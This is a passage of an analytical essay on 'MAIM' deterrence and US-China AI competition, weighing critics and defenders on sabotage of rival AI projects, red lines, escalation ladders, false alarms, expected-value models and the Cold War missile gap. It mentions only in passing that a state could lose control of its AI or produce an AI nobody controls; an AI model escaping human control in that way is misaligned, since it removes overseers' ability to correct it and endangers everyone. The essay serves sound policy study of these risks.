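The argument starts from rivals' fear of a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists. Such a state could develop weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September reply to critics, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. A state could also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its friends as well as its enemies.

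This fear depends on a large gap between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one will open. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Defenders of MAIM reply that a short lead could still be decisive if progress speeds up through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. If this made research ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would have made five years of progress, at the old pace, by the time the rival started.

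Deterrence also requires that rivals be able to sabotage an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state racing to build superintelligence would rather spend on development.

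Rivals that are frightened and able to act would then threaten sabotage. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little persuading. If every state expects its bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none will make one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow all sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

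*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they preserve the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper was meant as a prediction or a recommendation, and a commenter defending it under their article agreed that it could have been clearer. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director called the paper "a call to action". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several possible futures, suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may come about by default. A government could believe this prediction and still try to avoid such a regime.

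### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of responses in order of severity. For MAIM, it runs from covert sabotage that degrades a rival's training runs, through open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to stop and shows the saboteur whether those measures are enough. The last step is deterrence by punishment, because attacking targets unrelated to AI does nothing to make an AI project fail.

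Hendrycks and his co-authors also proposed measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss red lines and the escalation ladder with one another, and build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would allow inspections, which could help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

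The logic of MAIM requires a country to leave its own laboratories exposed to sabotage. If laboratories became immune to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls "dangerously unstable". This is hard to reconcile with keeping AI away from terrorists, since poor security also helps thieves. Moderate security might keep out a terrorist group while letting in a major intelligence service, but a state that stole the weights could lose them or pass them on.

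### Drawing a red line

A state that threatens sabotage has to specify what it forbids. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches human abilities) would be too vague a red line. They prefer to draw the line at the start of an intelligence recursion.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this line comes too late. A state that waited until a rival had deployed automated researchers would have almost no margin for error. The rival could also approach the line gradually, because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, brings other problems. A model that improves at programming in general also improves at AI research, so a ban on one would restrict the other. Developers cannot reliably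 predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training.

A state could pull far ahead without crossing the line of full automation. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice the original speed at 50 percent automation, ten times at 90 percent, and a hundred times at 99 percent. The state could keep a few people in the process and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

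Abecassis therefore prefers to draw lines earlier, at the concentration of compute or the production of advanced chips. The table gives rough judgements of each option.

| Possible red line | Could a rival see it? | Time left to respond | What else it would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | No, since nobody agrees what it means | Unknown | Unclear |
| Fully automated AI research | Partly, through spies or inspectors | Perhaps months, perhaps far less | Little |
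| Dangerous abilities, such as expert virology | Only by testing the model | Uncertain | Many general-purpose models |
| Very large concentrations of compute | Mostly | Long | Much ordinary AI development |
| Advanced chip production | Mostly | Longest | Most advanced computing |

The red lines that a rival could most easily see also forbid the most AI activity. A government that draws one gives up many of the ordinary benefits of AI, but *Superintelligence Strategy* seems to promise that states can keep those benefits while avoiding escalation.

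Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines announced in advance. Laws rely on undefined words such as "reasonable" and still affect what people do. No rival has blacked out the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond to each kind of cyberattack. States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show that the target had gone too far. Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, gives a similar example in a later essay. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

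The reply shows that a red line can be vague at the edges. But its examples all have clear cases, so it is less persuasive where nobody can recognise even a clear case. A long national blackout is obviously an attack, and a Russian jet over Warsaw is obviously an intrusion. Courts also settle what "reasonable" means, but no court could tell Washington and Beijing whether a training run had gone too far. The restraint over attacking power grids is weak evidence in any case, because fear of retaliation is only one of the likely reasons for it.

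### False alarms

Even a clear line will not deter if rivals cannot see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies will focus on chips, data centres and compute, which are easiest to count, although progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than comparable American ones.

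Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites, are hard to watch at once. Watching can also raise tensions, because a spy placed to monitor a rival's progress can steal its secrets. States would have reason to spread false information about how advanced their AI was.

These difficulties could lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance, or to see Chinese firms stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and decides to attack first.

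When real bids are rare, a larger share of alarms are false than people expect. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is attempting a recursion. Its opponent's spies would detect 90 percent of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases with no attempt. Only about 32 percent of alarms would then be genuine, so if every alarm led to sabotage, about two out of three attacks would hit a project that had crossed no line. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 percent, about 83 percent of alarms would be genuine. These figures are invented, but they show how much the plan depends on inspections.

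Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to act on a violation that it needs inspectors to see. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. Deterrence could plausibly lead states to accept inspections, since a government could demand access after seeing something merely suspicious. But in the early years, before any inspectors had arrived, the threats would then rest on the poorest intelligence.

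### A delay against an enormous prize

To deter a rival, sabotage also has to be effective. Abecassis notes that developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier saved version of the model, and that Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly. He has not yet seen a scenario in which sabotage halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited.

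RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote the most influential early critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that MAIM might not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by halting its own AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

A short model shows how strong this objection is. Let *G* be the value of reaching superintelligence, *K* the money spent on trying, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. Let *P* be any punishment beyond the loss of the project, and *L* the loss a state expects if it halts while its rival carries on. Racing is worth it on average if

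(1 − *q*)*G* − *K* − *qP* > −*L*.

The table assumes that *G* is 100 and *K* is 10, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | *P* | *L* | Racing pays unless *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage destroys only the project | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Sabotage comes with wider punishment | 50 | 0 | 60% |
| The rival would carry on | 0 | 20 | No value of *q* is enough |
| Wider punishment, and the rival would carry on | 50 | 20 | 73% |

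The RAND objection is right about sabotage that destroys only the project, which would have to succeed almost every time to deter a rival. If a state also threatens punishment, a lower success rate can be enough, but punishment is the part of the ladder most likely to lead to war. The table also supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that mutual restraint matters a great deal, because a state that trusts its rival to halt as well has much less reason to race. Verification could therefore do more for deterrence than better sabotage.

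The model leaves out attitudes to risk. Leaders who dislike gambling with a huge investment might hold back even when the expected gain from racing is positive, as Abecassis acknowledges. Leaders who thought a superintelligence might escape their control would also put a much lower value on *G*, so they would have less reason to race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend resources on protecting itself. If it went on hardening its projects and refused to negotiate, its intentions would be plain. This may be true, but a state that behaves like this has not been deterred. In that case sabotage would gain time, which helps only if governments use it to reach an agreement or make AI safer.

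### Whether anyone would attack

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest point is that the target of the sabotage could deter the saboteur. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to allow for a nuclear response, which the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review seemed to leave open. They might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who use the same American threat to show that ambiguity can deter, because if the threat protects the power grid, it should also give data centres some protection.

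Michael Mazarr, a co-author of the RAND critique, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a saboteur needs to stop only the most dangerous project, which depends on a few very large sites. The number of targets that matter depends on whether developers can spread a training run across many places, which they will have more reason to learn to do if they expect attacks.

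The historical precedents are mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and North Korea built the bomb anyway. The closest parallel to the United States and China today may be the American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. American leaders were very worried about a Chinese bomb, and in 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about action against the programme. Khrushchev was not interested, President Johnson's advisers decided the next year against attacking alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

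Defenders can reply that a rival's superintelligence might threaten America's survival in a way that a Chinese bomb did not. They also expect attitudes to change. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and Delaney thinks China might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start sabotage, but easier if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan.

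### The danger already in the race

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. The self-defence claim depends largely on timing. Strategists usually distinguish pre-emption (acting against an attack that is about to happen) from prevention (acting against a threat that might grow). Hendrycks and Khoja speak of pre-emption and imminent threats, but the original paper proposed "preventive sabotage", and a project months or years from producing a weapon fits prevention better. Preventive attacks are much harder to justify under international law.

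The best argument for MAIM is that the dangers its critics describe come from the race itself. Poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and the fear of falling behind would make states nervous even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never been written. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war to permanent inferiority. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, also predicts that the race will intensify as the technology gets closer. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather have governments agree on an escalation ladder and discuss red lines in advance than improvise in a crisis.

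This answers the complaint that MAIM invents the danger of premature attacks, but it does not show that MAIM is the best way to manage that danger. An escalation ladder makes things safer if states would otherwise attack without one, but preparing to attack adds a risk if they would not have attacked at all. Mazarr thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce such a moment. Much of their disagreement about deterrence comes from this disagreement about how AI will develop.

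### MAIM without MAD

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction on seven features. Five are familiar conditions of nuclear deterrence, such as a recognisable act, clear attribution and a second-strike capability. The other two are that nuclear weapons do not act on their own and that both sides understand the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney judged that MAIM clearly lacked four of the seven and were unsure about the remaining three.

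Hendrycks and Khoja reject the test. They write that they used MAD as a teaching parallel, while the case for MAIM rests on features of AI itself. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, but a state practising MAIM acts before its rival succeeds, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. MAIM does not depend on attribution either, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They add that MAD succeeded although its assumptions did not fully hold, and that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can build something sturdier.

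Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not need a second strike, but only partly right that it does not need attribution. A state can ruin a training run anonymously, but they also want early sabotage to act as a warning, and an anonymous warning may look like an accident or the work of another country. The other features MAIM lacks matter for any threat, nuclear or not, because the target has to know what is forbidden and the threatening state has to see when it happens.

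Setting MAD aside also weakens the case for MAIM, because MAD's record can no longer serve as evidence that MAIM would be stable. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because it relies on each side being ready to strike first against the other's AI projects. A defender could say that the remaining nuclear arsenals should still discourage both sides from escalating all the way. That is a reasonable point, but it means that the stability would come from nuclear weapons rather than from MAIM.

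The name MAIM therefore misleads people, and the argument does not need it. "Assured" is the most misleading word, since sabotage is uncertain at every step. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* noted how effective such evocative acronyms are. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that presented MAIM to the public, claims that Soviet scientists achieved parity about four years after the first American bomb. The Soviet Union had only tested its first bomb by then, and it did not match the American arsenal until the 1970s.

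MAIM would be better named after efforts to stop states getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison would lead readers to ask how often sabotage has stopped a determined state, and what would happen if the target could hit back as hard as the attacker.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later put numbers on the argument. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.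 Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
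| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these numbers, effective sabotage is more likely to lead to American restraint than defiance, but only by three to two. Defiance would not always lead to war, since the United States might move its projects underground and continue them.

Delaney calls the three premises "largely independent". He does not need this assumption if his second and third figures already take the earlier premises as given, as he says they do, but they may not do so fully. He notes that China will be less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, so the second figure depends on what China thinks about the third. American voters might also be much less willing to back down if China could cause a six-month delay only by physical strikes. If each figure were instead estimated without taking the other premises as given, the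 chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, depending on how the premises are correlated.

The next table changes one premise at a time and leaves the other two alone.

| Premise changed | Result at 30% | Result at Delaney's figure | Result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| China causes a six-month delay | 13% | 25% | 38% |
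| The United States backs down | 13% | 25% | 38% |

A reader who agrees with Mazarr that superintelligence will arrive gradually might put the first premise at 30 percent, which gives an 11 percent chance. Being certain of any one premise would raise the result to at most 42 percent. To get above 50 percent, a reader would need to be about 80 percent confident in each of the three.

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second premise already includes such a delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of one, whatever the United States does next. He also leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the United States sees the threat and holds back before China attacks anything. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his second premise counts only delays that attacks cause. His 25 percent is better read as the chance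 that sabotage forces a settlement than as the chance that the threat alone deters.

Delaney treats whether MAIM would be a good thing as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long slowdown, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is almost impossible without a pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who fears nuclear winter above all would not. He notes that research on verification and AI safety would help in either case.

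### The proposal in 2026

RAND researchers have moved towards the opposite advice. In April 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Both plans would have states protect the data centres that MAIM would leave exposed, so a government cannot fully follow MAIM and either of these plans.

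Mazarr also found few signs that either government thinks the way MAIM predicts. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese thinking described a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. If he is right, Delaney's 70 percent estimate for the first premise is too high for now, although the probability could rise quickly after a sudden breakthrough.

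Some American rhetoric could raise the perceived value of winning the AI race. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion article that cites *Superintelligence Strategy* against him. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also starts from the idea that the winner could take everything, but it concludes that the losers would not wait for that to happen.

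## Is competition in AI an arms race?

Trump, the supporters of MAIM and many of its critics all speak of a race to build AI, but they do not all mean the same kind of race. A policy that suits one kind can be harmful in another.

An arms race is a military build-up in which rival states expand their forces faster than usual because each is responding to the other. A state that replaces its old weapons is not in an arms race, even if its neighbour is doing the same. In a technology race, states or firms compete to reach a technical result first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Moon landing. In ordinary commerce, firms compete for customers, and a firm that falls behind loses money but not its security.

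| Activity | Closest description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine developing autonomous drones | Arms race | Two enemies quickly answer each other's weapons |
| American and Chinese military AI | Possibly the start of an arms race | They are rivals, but each might modernise anyway |
| State support for advanced chips and models | Technology race | Each government wants a lead with civilian and military uses |
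| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google training new models | Commercial competition and a technology race | Firms want customers, and some want to build superhuman AI first |
| Offices, factories and hospitals adopting AI | Economic competition | There is no finish line, and both countries can gain |

Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. She cites only two authors for the first point, but the reasoning is persuasive. For example, if a Chinese hospital uses AI to read scans, the United States does not need to build anything in response.

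Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, doubts that even military competition in AI is an arms race. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), he argues that spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than military spending does in an arms race, and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition". At that share, doubling AI spending in a year would raise the total budget by only about 1 percent.

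The result depends on the measure, however. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which works out at about 31 percent a year. Software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft, and private firms pay for most of the research, so a serious military competition in AI might barely show in a defence budget.

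Competition in AI may be dangerous even if "arms race" is the wrong name for it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that arms races do not reliably cause war. The risk of war depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the two sides are reacting to each other. But arms races have been most dangerous between states that were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

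### The missile gap

The Cold War also shows how a state can race against a rival's imaginary lead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. A month later a panel chaired by H. Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers at their bases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy, then a senator, attacked Eisenhower over the "missile gap" from 1958 and made it a theme of his presidential campaign.

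American officials knew that the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build, and many people treated these estimates as forecasts of how many it would build.

| Date | Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence estimate | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
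| August 1958 | Intelligence estimate | 100 possible in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | Newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop | As many as 1,500 by 1963, against 130 American ones |
| June 1961 | Intelligence estimate | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | Intelligence estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later research | Historians | About 4 |

Satellite photographs lowered American estimates of the number of Soviet missiles. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a CORONA spy satellite, and it showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The first Soviet missiles were so large that they had to be moved by rail. Analysts therefore searched along the railways, and over the next year they ruled out most of the suspected bases. In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made the American lead public, saying the United States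 had 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on six submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles.

The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. Kennedy had sped up work on Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles early in 1961, and by 1967 the United States had the 656 submarine launchers and 1,000 Minutemen that McNamara listed in his speech on deterrence. McNamara admitted there that this was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few missiles but could have built many. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not be certain, so he prepared for the worst case. He thought the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

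Many historians also think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. If so, an American build-up that began over fears of a Soviet lead that did not exist helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

American officials had made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when they overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet, partly by extrapolating from the aircraft that a U-2 photographed at a single base. In response, the US Air Force built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

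### Is the evidence better for AI?

Claims about an AI gap can concern how good Chinese models are, how much China spends, or what its leaders intend. The evidence is best on the models, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones and American researchers can run and test them. In 1957, by contrast, nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect a Soviet missile. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Testing published models also doesn't show how good the unpublished ones are.

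Claims about spending are less reliable. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The private investment figures in Transformer point the other way. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese government spending is harder to see, so these figures do not disprove Wang's claim, but he had an interest in the matter because his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In the 1950s the Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, likewise gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA did.

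Claims about intentions most resemble the missile gap. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The missile gap was an overestimate, but American estimates of Soviet weapons were sometimes too low. Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that the intelligence agencies had usually underestimated Soviet missile deployments during the 1960s. Most American estimators had also expected the first Soviet bomb to come several years later than it did, in 1949. Someone who dismisses every warning about Chinese AI because of the missile gap is making the mistake Jervis described, of generalising from how one case turned out.

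### Two games

The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing often say China would race whatever the United States did. Two simple games from game theory show how much depends on that claim. In both, each of two countries chooses to race or to hold, which means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice. Higher numbers are better.

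| Own choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Hold | 4 | 3 |
| Hold | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

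The only difference in the assurance game is that a country would rather hold alongside its rival than race ahead alone, perhaps because racing could produce an AI that nobody controls. A country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds with probability *p*, the average value of holding is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the average value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 0.5.

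In this game, talk of a race can create one. Suppose each government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold. Holding then has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold and each gets 4. Now suppose speeches, lobbying and alarming reports persuade American officials that the chance of China holding is 40 percent. Their expected payoff is now 2.2 for holding and 2.4 for racing, so the United States races. China sees this and races too, and each country gets 2. American officials can now cite China's racing as proof that they were right, although China had no plan to race until the United States did.

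A state may also race because it thinks its rival may be frightened into racing. Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that China would prefer to hold, and a 20 percent chance that American rhetoric would frighten such a China into racing. The probability that China holds then falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, and the United States races.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs, which people disagree about. Someone who thinks the winner would dominate the world will put a lower value on holding while the rival races. If that value falls from 1 to 0, a country should hold only if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will hold. Someone who thinks a race would probably be disastrous for everyone will put a lower value on both countries racing. If that value falls from 2 to 1, holding is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold.

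In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race would leave less time for safety. If racing doubled the speed of AI development, for example, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country might need a large lead to dominate the others, and rivals could catch up by stealing or imitating its models.

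Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only in a narrow sense. In their revised table, racing and holding are both worth 3 if the rival holds, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding is worth 0. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. Their argument also needs cooperation to bring benefits of its own. If those benefits raise the value of both countries holding from 3 to 4, holding is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 0.5, as in the assurance game. They also note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, in which case a country might do better to hold even if its rival was certain to race.

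### Does racing make things safer?

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and still want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. One study that Hatz reviews gives his argument some support, because technology races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous in its model. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes both that the United States could reach superintelligence before China attacked and that it would then use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use it that way.

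The papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned in 2025 reach different conclusions about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and might make conflict less likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, as he says companies already do. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but the missile gap suggests that racing states are not open. Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had because the uncertainty helped him, and a government behind in AI might do the same.

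James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that winning an AI race would bring less advantage than the racers think. He doubts that AGI could enable a disarming first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, because nobody could rehearse either one and the other side could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If he is right, losing the race would not leave a nuclear power at its rival's mercy. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to neutralise their weapons could be as dangerous as a true one. In 1958, for example, American officials reacted to missiles that did not exist.

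### Are the United States and China racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gave an early warning about describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the risks of this description from those of an actual race, which could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They thought the description had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found similar worries among later critics, who say that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and encourages a military build-up that then seems to confirm it.

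ÓhÉigeartaigh's later work is more sceptical. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the idea of a US–China race for global dominance "a fiction" in important respects. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. In a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. American companies and officials use the story to win contracts, to justify restricting chip sales and, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, to argue against regulation.

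Chinese policy is the sceptics' best evidence. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would require.

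Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries, that many leading models have public weights, and that governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems. Rendall and colleagues argue that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win a race would be unlikely to allow such sales to its rival.

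These works are less independent than they look. The Transformer article is by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on his research, both in their own paper and in their later one with Rendall. A government racing in secret would also leave the race out of its published plans, just as the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project until it had used the bomb. But a secret AI project would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a plan.

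Others think the race is obvious. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The race among companies is easy to document. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The companies are spending private money and are not buying weapons with it, so this is not an arms race. But their spending does mean that the technology is advancing about as fast as companies can pay for it, whatever governments intend.

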